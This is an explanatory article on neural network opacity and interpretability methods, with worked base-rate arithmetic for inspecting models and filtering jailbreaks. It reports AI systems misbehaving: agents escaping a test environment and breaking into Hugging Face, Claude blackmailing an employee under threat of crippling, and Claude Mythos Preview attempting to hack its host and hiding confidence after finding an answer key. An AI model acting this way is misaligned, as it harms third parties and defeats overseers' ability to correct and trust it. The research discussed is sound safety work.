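# Opacity of neural networks as a common cause of misalignment, misuse and loss of human understanding

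## What it means to call a neural network opaque

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights, and the large language models behind today's chatbots have billions of them. A company that owns such a model can read every weight and run the model as often as it likes. Yet the company cannot fully say what the model has learned, what it will do in a situation nobody has tried, or why it gave a particular answer. Opacity is this gap between having every weight and knowing what the weights make the model do, and why. Interpretability research tries to close the gap by explaining a network's behavior from its internal workings.

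People blame the opacity of neural networks for dangers that otherwise have little in common: models may have aims their makers never intended, criminals may talk a model into helping them, and public offices may no longer be able to explain their own decisions. If opacity does contribute to all of these dangers, progress in one line of research could make them all less likely.

### Weights that nobody wrote

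Training starts from random weights. A program shows the network an example, such as a sentence with the next word missing, and measures how far the network's guess is from the right answer. It uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have made the guess less wrong. The program adjusts every weight slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with more examples until the guesses are good. People choose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error, but nobody chooses the individual weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and in almost all cases do not.

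Ordinary software is different. Suppose a program has to add two numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 50 gives 37 (mathematicians call this addition modulo 113). A programmer can write one line of code that adds the numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. Anyone who can read that line knows what the program will do with every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tried, and can trace a wrong answer to the code.

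Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on the same task, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network had somewhat over 200,000 weights, judging by the dimensions they report. At first it only memorized the training pairs, answering them perfectly and the others poorly. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it also answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly.

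Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network did so from its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The network places each number on a circle, using sines and cosines, and adds two numbers by adding their angles, which looks nothing like the programmer's line. It gives every candidate answer $c$ a score that follows $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$; the score peaks when $c$ is the correct sum. One circle separates the candidates badly. On the circle with $k = 14$, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network adds up the scores from five circles ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the answer that is off by 8 gets about 1.4. Removing the frequencies of those five circles reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95%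 of frequencies improved it slightly.

Someone who checked all 12,769 answers would find them correct but would not learn that the network uses circles, or which of several possible methods it follows. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described networks that do the same kind of sum by a different procedure, often running several imperfect copies of it in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then presented both procedures as versions of one, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Researchers were thus still revising their description of this toy network two years after they had every number in it. Similar circles also appear outside toy networks. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes an addition module inside a model that computes 6 + 8 as several smaller sums in parallel,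 each using the remainders from division by a different number, including 2, 5 and 10.

This case was easy because the researchers already knew the right answer for every possible input. Large models have no complete list of inputs to check, and researchers dispute how much anyone can read from their individual neurons. An inspector also needs different evidence for two kinds of opacity, which *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes, following Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the weights, and inference opacity means that they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output.

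### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell pointed out that people use the word "opacity" for at least three conditions, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates. The first is concealment, where the owner restricts who may see the system. The second is technical illiteracy, where the observer lacks the training to understand the system. The third is a mismatch between optimization over a great many dimensions and the way people reason, which keeps everyone, including the builder, from understanding the system. The definition of opacity given above refers to this third condition.

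The remedy depends on the cause of the opacity. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives COMPAS, a statistical tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, as an example of secrecy. A reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the law made the owner hand it over. Where people lack the expertise to understand a system, *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggested better education and independent experts to advise those affected. Expertise helps only up to a point. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that a person competent to understand a model in principle may fail in practice because it has too many weights to go through.

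Interpretability is best suited to opacity that comes from complexity, though it may not solve even that. It can also help with opacity that comes from a lack of expertise when it yields explanations a layperson can follow, a use considered in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018). It does nothing about secrecy, since even a perfect method for reading weights is useless to someone who can't get the weights from their owner. The most capable commercial models are both secret and complex, and an owner can use the complexity as an excuse. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that claims of technical opacity can help decision-makers escape accountability. It adds that disclosing a system's objectives or training data is useful even when the model itself is hard to interpret.

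Rost also argues that full access to weights and training logs may not be enough to predict what a model will do, because recent models detect when they are being tested and adjust their behavior. This seems right for an evaluator who has the weights but can only observe the model's behavior, though not obviously for one who could interpret the weights.

### What an inspector can reach

How much an inspector can find out depends first on what access the owner gives. The usual labels for levels of access are confusing because papers define them differently, so plain names are safer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access that includes some activations, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a deployed system's logs and prompts but none of its internals.

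| What the inspector has | One question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Does the model give dangerous help when someone asks in any of these thousand ways? |
| Activations | While the model processed this request, did its internal state mark the request as harmful? |
| Weights | What changed inside the model between the version that passed the tests and this one? |
| Training records | Which training examples produced this behavior? |

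Querying a model can show that it has a behavior but is a poor way to show that it lacks one, because no sample covers all possible inputs and the result depends on how skilfully the evaluator asks. To use activations, the numbers computed inside the model, an inspector typically trains a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as harmfulness from them. Someone with the weights can run the model at will, compute any activation, compare versions and train the model further. An inspector could have training records without the weights, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats code, documentation, data and internal test results as a separate kind of access.

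People outside an AI developer can mostly only query its models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they rarely if ever receive model internals or training data, and the developer decides what they do get. Access remained limited even after an emergency. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the investigation that followed when autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, worked from seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

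More access to a model does not always make an inspection better. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which it did help, where a team with weights and training data found a model's hidden objective and a team with only queries did not. In their own experiments, they trained small networks to act as auditors and varied the access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor. The number of queries and the auditor's size mattered more than access for measuring how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who reports the model's response to a different input. For detecting lies by four language models, access to a single layer of activations made the crucial difference, and more access did not always help with kinds of lie the auditor had not trained on. These results are lower bounds, since a better method might achieve more with the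 same access.

### Misalignment, misuse and erosion

In misalignment, the harm starts with the model, which acts on an aim that its makers did not intend. The model may have a hidden goal, meaning an aim or disposition that it acts on in some situations and does not disclose. Opacity contributes to misalignment because training and testing both work on outward behavior. A model with the intended aim and one that merely behaves well under test can give identical answers, much as two networks can compute the same sums by different procedures.

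Misuse begins with a person who wants help with something harmful, such as a biological weapon or a break-in. Developers train models to refuse such requests and add filters, but users look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past these safeguards. The developer cannot list everything dangerous the model has learned from its training data, and cannot show that no jailbreak remains. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards. Its capabilities therefore matter more than its willingness to help.

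Erosion is the gradual loss of human understanding of, and influence over, institutions that delegate decisions to AI. It can happen without a rogue model or a malicious user. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) predicts that language models used in administration and production will displace steps that people could previously examine. United Nations University's *Rational opacity governing intelligence beyond understanding* argues that people can question, appeal and sometimes overturn a flawed human judgment, but have little practical chance of doing so when a biased algorithm handles millions of decisions a day. But institutions were hard to understand before AI. *Potential negative effects of artificial intelligence in Kazakhstan's public sector* found through interviews that people already deferred to digital systems they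 only partly understood. Some erosion would presumably continue even if every network were readable.

### A shared driver is not a sole cause

A shared driver is a condition that affects the probability of several separate routes to catastrophe. High blood pressure, for example, raises the risk of stroke, heart attack and kidney failure, so treating it lowers all three risks. People with normal blood pressure also have strokes.

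Let $p_i(o)$ be the probability of catastrophe by route $i$ at opacity level $o$, with everything else fixed. Opacity is a shared driver if $p_i$ rises with $o$ for at least two routes. It would be the sole cause of a route only if $p_i(0) = 0$, which is much harder to believe. Even without opacity, a company under commercial pressure might release a model whose bad aims it understood perfectly, a thief can misuse a model, and an office can hand its decisions to readable rules that nobody reads.

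The definition also requires that making a protective task easier changes what people then do. If they would act the same way, the probability stays the same, even if opacity does make the task harder. The effects don't have to be equal, so the size of the effect on each route has to be estimated separately.

### Amodei's argument of April 2025

The best-known case for opacity as a common source of risk comes from the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, starts from the contrast with ordinary software. When a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, it does so because a person programmed that in. When a generative model summarizes a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it chose those words. From this he draws the conclusion that many of the risks of generative AI are ultimately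 consequences of opacity, and would be much easier to address if people could interpret the models. His premises are these:

1. Developers do not understand a model's internal mechanisms, so they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behavior that they did not intend, and they struggle to rule it out. Training might produce deception or a drive for power, and asking the model is an unreliable way to find out. The same ignorance makes it hard to prove that the danger is real, which keeps the debate polarized.
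2. There are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, and the only way to discover one is to stumble on it by trial. A developer who could look inside might be able to block all of them systematically.
3. Developers cannot reliably keep dangerous knowledge out of a model or stop the model from divulging it. Interpretability might let them characterize what dangerous knowledge is there.
4. Where the law requires an explanation for a decision, as with mortgage assessments, opacity is a legal bar to using the models at all. It also keeps them out of settings where a few mistakes could do great harm.

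The first premise concerns misalignment, and the next two concern misuse. He hopes for one remedy for both, a kind of brain scan for models that would detect tendencies to lie or seek power as well as weaknesses to jailbreaks. He is open about having a commercial interest, since Anthropic means to sell interpretability to industries that pay for explanations. The essay's statement that no unexpected behavior had yet reached a major level of concern is now out of date, because he wrote it before the Hugging Face break-in.

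The fourth premise differs from the others because it describes a missed benefit. It may even weaken the case that opacity causes erosion. A rule requiring explanations keeps opaque models out of mortgage decisions, and better interpretability would allow models to be used there. Amodei does not discuss this, and he does not argue anywhere in the essay that opacity causes erosion. He comes closest when he says it would be basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how systems central to the economy and national security work. He does not explain how institutions would lose their understanding, or how a brain scan of a model would help them keep it.

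The claim to be tested here therefore goes further than his. If opacity is a common cause of misalignment, misuse and loss of human understanding, then a large enough advance in interpretability would make catastrophe less likely by all three routes. The main rival view is that such an advance would mostly reduce the risk from one of them, probably misalignment, and that the other two would depend on secrecy, law and institutional habits.

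## Reading a trained model: methods and their reach

Better interpretability could lower each risk, but how much depends partly on what researchers can already read from a trained model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer of the network adds to this list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Each neuron in the MLP computes a single number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream.

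A reading is a claim that some pattern in a model's internal numbers represents something, such as a harmful request. The pattern might accompany harmful requests without affecting the model's output. Researchers therefore test a reading by changing the pattern while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected.

### Probes

A linear probe turns activations into a score for one property by multiplying each activation by a learned number and adding up the results. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained such probes to predict features of a model's input. They varied how many neurons a probe could use to see how widely the model spreads each feature across its neurons.

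Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* imagines a model with three neurons, whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) on texts about cats. Suppose they average (0.2, 0.1, 0.15) on other texts. The simplest probe takes the difference between the two averages, $w = (0.6, -0.1, 0.2)$, as the cat direction, and gives new activations $x$ the score $w \cdot x$. The cat average scores 0.55 and the other average scores 0.14, so a natural cutoff is halfway between them, at 0.345. Here is what the probe does with three new texts:

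| Text | Activations | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kitten asleep | (0.7, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.42 − 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.46 | Correct alarm |
| "The cat is out of the bag" | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.06 − 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.01 | Miss, if the inspector wants every use of the concept |
| A fox in a garden | (0.75, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.45 − 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.41 | False alarm |

The probe misses the idiom because the training texts had no figures of speech, and the model may represent cats as pets and cats in idioms along different directions. Real probes use thousands of activations but can fail in the same way.

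A researcher intervenes by adding or subtracting a multiple of $w$ while the model runs. Astral Codex Ten describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude learned that the company would cripple it and found material it could use to blackmail the employee responsible. Strengthening a "desperation" direction made blackmail more likely, and strengthening a "calm" direction made it less likely. Other results are less clear. Anthropic used a probe to look for signs that Claude Mythos Preview registered that it was being tested, and found them 8–17% of the time. When researchers suppressed the corresponding direction, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but its tendency to deceive hardly changed. Nobody knows how much of the model's awareness the suppression removed, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would behave with no awareness of being tested.

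Probes need so little compute that they can run constantly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to earn its reward, and developers also use probes to filter misuse. But a developer who penalizes a model during training for triggering a probe may teach it to represent the same concept elsewhere.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

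A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. To list everything a model represents, researchers need a basic unit to list. The neuron, the obvious candidate, soon looked unsuitable because many neurons responded to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition. A network that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept a direction across several neurons and let the directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent five concepts. Their activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the concepts are five directions in that plane, 72° apart. When only concept 1 is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ along the two neighboring directions, and negative along the other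 two. Any cutoff between 0.31 and 1 therefore picks out the right concept. But if concepts 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, their sum has length 0.62 and points exactly along direction 2. Concept 2 then seems to be present, while the readings for the two active concepts drop to 0.19 each. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple".

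The packing therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, superposition can arise in training when useful features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most of the data.

Researchers can try to separate concepts packed like this with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It takes in activations $x$ and computes a much longer list $f = \phi(W_e x + b_e)$, where $\phi$ sets most entries to zero. It then rebuilds the activations from that list alone as $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$. Training reduces the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ while keeping few entries of $f$ active. Researchers call each entry a feature and hope that it stands for one concept. Software labels each feature by summarizing the inputs that activate it, as *The Misery of Mechanistic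 Interpretability* (2026) describes.

*Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes the best-known intervention on a feature. Anthropic added the vector for a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to Claude's representation of every word, and the model mentioned the bridge in its answer to every question.

Later results were disappointing. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that decomposed the same model got different features. A feature labeled "God" might also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no visible connection to religion. The features also generally did no better than simpler methods on practical tasks such as lie detection. Even an accurate label can mislead. When Claude Mythos Preview tried to hack the computer it was running on, features for security risks and unsafe code were active. When Anthropic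 suppressed them, the model became more aggressive. The features had apparently been part of its reasons for holding back, which nobody could have learned from the inputs that activated them.

### Circuit tracing

Researchers trace circuits to find out how a model got from a question to its answer, which a list of active features does not show. They replace each MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input, so that every step of the computation passes through labeled features. For one prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection between them. These contributions form a graph that leads from the words of the prompt to the next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies circuit tracing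 to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a variety of contexts.

The graph describes the substitute network, which only approximates the original model. Researchers therefore take a feature that appears important in the graph, suppress it in the original model, and check whether the answer changes as expected. Even a confirmed graph covers only one prompt, and the model may reach a similar answer to another prompt by a different path.

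Some recent work avoids the substitute. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for groups of neurons that do the same job across many prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that start with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers kept these six and four neurons that are always on, and removed all the other MLP computation in those layers. The model's predictions barely changed. The median KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical, was 0.053. This is good evidence about a very small piece of grammar. Many prompts remained unexplained, either because the search missed the relevant groups or because no small group produces the behavior.

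### Turning activations into words

Researchers can also train a language model, called an activation verbalizer, to write a sentence about another model's activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for getting facts about the text or the other model right. Astral Codex Ten describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview came across the answer key. The verbalizer's description of Mythos's activations included the idea that too much confidence would look suspicious, and Mythos gave the correct answer with low confidence.

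That match between description and behavior is encouraging, but a verbalizer is itself an opaque network. It tends to output a guess when it has no good answer, and it may miss kinds of misbehavior absent from its training. If it is a copy of the model under inspection, it may also share that model's faults. A natural language autoencoder adds a partial check by turning the description back into activations, which researchers can compare with the originals. A close match shows that the text carries the information in the activations, though possibly not in its plain English meaning. For a stronger test, researchers could change the activations in line with the description and see whether the behavior changes accordingly.

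In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers published the Jacobian lens, a method that needs no second language model, in a paper on verbalizable representations, which are those a model can put into words. The lens measures how a small change in the activations $h$ at one layer would alter the model's later tendency to output a given word. If $s$ is the model's score for "France", the rates of change $\partial s / \partial h$ form a direction. On a single prompt, this direction also reflects associations specific to that prompt. For example, in a British text about the Napoleonic Wars, anything to do with enemies makes "France" more likely. Averaging over many prompts removes much of this effect. The averaged direction then works like the $w$ of a probe, but finding it doesn't require collecting texts about France.

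The intervention experiments are unusually persuasive. When researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the concept "France" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that concept with "China", Claude named China's currency. When they inserted a concept and asked Claude what it was thinking about, it named that concept.

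The lens shows only what the model could say, so it misses any process that never comes close to being put into words. It can also be noisy, because the rates of change it averages are very unreliable at some positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort activations into clusters and mostly discard those that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, this revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably.

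### The dispute over neurons

Researchers developed these methods because they thought individual neurons made no sense. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had given up on neurons too early, including himself, as he had helped make the case for superposition. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He attributes most other apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

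Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2–4%. By contrast, a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

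These figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and counted whole neurons rather than poles. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons, and those two jobs may differ. The earlier project also relied on the automated explanations available at the time. The new figure allows for offshoots, and Cammarata says it depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one counts. He asks readers to treat it as a rough guide.

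Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Most of the jump from 1.7% to 90% therefore happened with the model held fixed, so it must come from better tools and a different standard for what counts as one meaning. Nobody has measured how much each contributed. The newsletter thezvi calls the work an important update but says that the jump does not reflect the field's true progress.

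Results in other tests also depend heavily on the choice of tool and network. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a small language model described each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most. It then used only that description to judge which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 87% of the time for a network built to keep few neurons active. The paper reports this as a 43% improvement over an ordinary network with the same predictive performance, which implies about 61% for the ordinary network.

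Understanding a neuron requires knowing what it adds to the output as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both and tested its interpretations by switching neurons off. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" to the output for prompts on two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the Gospel of John. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which supports Cammarata on the narrow question of arbitrary mixing. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

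### How many neurons an inspector must read

In November, Cammarata's colleagues followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They claim that few neurons matter at a time, that people can describe these neurons concisely, and that the descriptions predict when the neurons will fire. They tested the first claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

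Later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended this test to 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that aren't divided into experts, though in one of them by only 40%. The study also recounted the neurons kept in the model that Tigges and colleagues had used. They had left untouched one expert that processes every token, and with that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. The study is an unreviewed blog post by newcomers, but its arithmetic is easy to follow and they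 invited Goodfire to find mistakes.

The number of unexplained neurons matters more than their share to someone who wants to know everything that went into an answer. If the share were 3%, in line with Cammarata's estimate for a different model, about 8,600 of 286,000 neurons would remain unexplained for every token.

This gives some weight to an objection from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role, even in a plan to take over the world, when it fires together with a neuron for socks. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he also thinks that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely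 and that the essay doesn't significantly change the big picture. Cammarata would reply that each neuron researchers explain constrains the explanation of its neighbors, so understanding compounds. That may well be true, but it doesn't guarantee a complete picture. Cammarata also suggests that this kind of study might be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls that idea highly speculative.

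The choice of texts also matters, because a description that holds on ordinary documents may fail on the very inputs that worry a safety inspector. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls for the same tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from full reverse engineering before this dispute began. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would work directly on problems blocking safe advanced AI and judge its progress by experiment. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes the team's view that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviors that matter today, those of large models acting over long periods in complex environments. The Hugging Face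 break-in involved this kind of behavior. Henry searched the 91-page report on it by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found no mention of activations or interpretability. The investigators worked mainly from what the agents had written.

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change: newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Anthropic increasingly needs to find out why a model misbehaved.

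Amodei's essay of April 2025 set the aim that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. When Lindsey's update appeared, Anthropic had between four weeks and thirteen months left, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. The new priorities keep this aim and arguably suit it better than the old ones did, because a probe can detect cheating even if nobody understands the rest of the network. Current methods can detect particular problems that somebody has already described, but nobody can tell whether they detect most problems, because nobody has a full list of a model's problems.

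The change also affects whether one advance would lower several risks together. Amodei hoped that a single "brain scan" of a model would do so, but a probe for harmful requests does not detect hidden goals. Laboratories that build one detector at a time therefore have to make progress on each risk separately, even if the detectors share techniques. The table shows the situation at the end of 2026.

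| What an inspector wants to read | How far this is possible today | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a known concept is active | Often, with a probe | Cases unlike the probe's training examples |
| An unspoken step, such as "France" in the Eiffel Tower question | Often, with the Jacobian lens | Noise, and steps that no word expresses |
| The main job of one neuron | For most neurons in the models studied, if Cammarata is right | Weak activations, unusual texts and a loose standard for "one job" |
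| How a model reached one short answer | For some prompts, by tracing a circuit | Errors in the substitute network, and many prompts without a compact explanation |
| Why an agent acted as it did over a long task | In fragments that suggest hypotheses | Long, complex episodes, and verbalizers that guess |
| Everything a model knows or aims at | Not possible | Hundreds of thousands of relevant neurons per token, and no complete list to check against |

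## Deciding how reliable an inspection must be

A probe that catches nine out of ten bad cases may be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Its miss rate is the share of real problems it misses, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags as problems. How far to trust a result depends on both rates and on how common the problem is.

Stefan Axelsson made this point about computer break-ins in 2000, and *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his medical example. In the example, a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test for it has a 1% false alarm rate. In a population of a million, 100 people are ill, but about 10,000 healthy people test positive. Even if the test finds every ill person, a positive result is right only about 1% of the time. People tend to look at the low false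 alarm rate and forget how rare the disease is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

Anyone setting a standard for an inspection therefore needs to settle five things:

1. **The decision.** A developer may release a model or hold it back, and a government may or may not accuse another of cheating. A test that could not change the decision is not worth running.
2. **The base rate**, meaning how common the problem is among the cases tested. Usually people know only a plausible range.
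3. **The cost of each error.** If a miss costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$, and the problem is present with probability $p$, acting on the suspicion is worthwhile when $pM > (1-p)F$, or $p > F/(F+M)$.
4. **Adaptation.** A model, a user or a state may change its behavior in response to the test.
5. **The audience.** A developer can act on a private hunch, but a court or a rival government needs evidence it can check.

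The three cases below use illustrative numbers.

### One model in a hundred has a hidden goal

Suppose 1 model in 100 has a hidden goal, and a test flags 90% of those models and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Of the 585 flagged models, 90 have a hidden goal, or about 15%. Of the 9,415 models that pass, 10 have a hidden goal, or about 0.1%.

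Nobody knows the real base rate, and the results depend heavily on it:

| Share of models with a hidden goal | Chance that a flagged model has one | Chance that a passing model has one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

An alarm that is right 15% of the time is still a good reason to investigate. Whether a pass is a good enough reason to release the model depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If releasing a bad model does 100 times as much harm as holding back a good one, the developer should hold back any model with more than about a 1% chance of having a hidden goal. That means releasing models that pass the test and holding back those that fail. If the harm is 1,000 times as great, the limit drops to just under 0.1%, and even a model that passes is slightly above it. The developer should then hold back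 every model whatever the result, so this test alone is no help in deciding whether to release one.

This calculation also assumes that the developer can average losses over many releases. But if a sufficiently powerful model has a hidden goal, the developer may have no chance to correct the mistake of releasing it. If developers release 100 models that have each passed inspection, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one has a hidden goal is about 10%.

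The 90% detection rate is probably the least well supported number in the example. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples needed to measure such a rate for strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve a goal. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only be following a reflex, and one told to play a liar may only be role-playing. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that an apparent lie is an honest statement. A detector could catch 90% of these cases but far fewer cases of strategic deception. If its true detection rate were 50%, a pass would reduce the chance of a hidden goal only from 1% to about 0.5%.

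### Ten malicious queries among ten million

A provider might receive 10 million queries a day, of which one in a million is malicious. A filter that detects 90% of malicious queries and has a false alarm rate of 0.1% would catch 9 of the 10 malicious queries and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flagged query in 1,100 would be malicious.

The same false alarm rate would be much less of a problem if attacks were more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defense against impersonation that also wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless interactions, but in a setting where one interaction in a thousand is an attack. In that setting, 47.4% of the defense's interventions are correct. The AUROC, a common laboratory score for detectors, would be the same in both settings. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly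 chosen good one, so it doesn't depend on how rare the bad cases are.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning systems for detecting intrusions still had rates around 1%, and a rare exception reached 0.1%.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on how the provider responds. Asking users to rephrase would cause a small annoyance for one harmless query in a thousand. Reporting them to the police would mean accusing about 10,000 innocent people a day to catch 9 guilty ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly suggests that more false alarms may be justified when an alarm leads to calling a customer back before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

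The provider can also add a slower second check that examines only the flagged queries. If it also detects 90% of the malicious ones and raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones, about 8 malicious queries and 100 harmless ones would remain. Reading these at five minutes each would take staff 9 hours a day, compared with more than 800 hours for the original alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* favors this kind of arrangement, because tuning a detector to raise fewer false alarms risks missing real attacks, while human analysts can sift through extra alerts. But the two checks together catch only 81% of malicious queries, and these figures assume that their errors are unrelated. A harmless question about toxins that the filter wrongly flags may well be flagged by the second check too.

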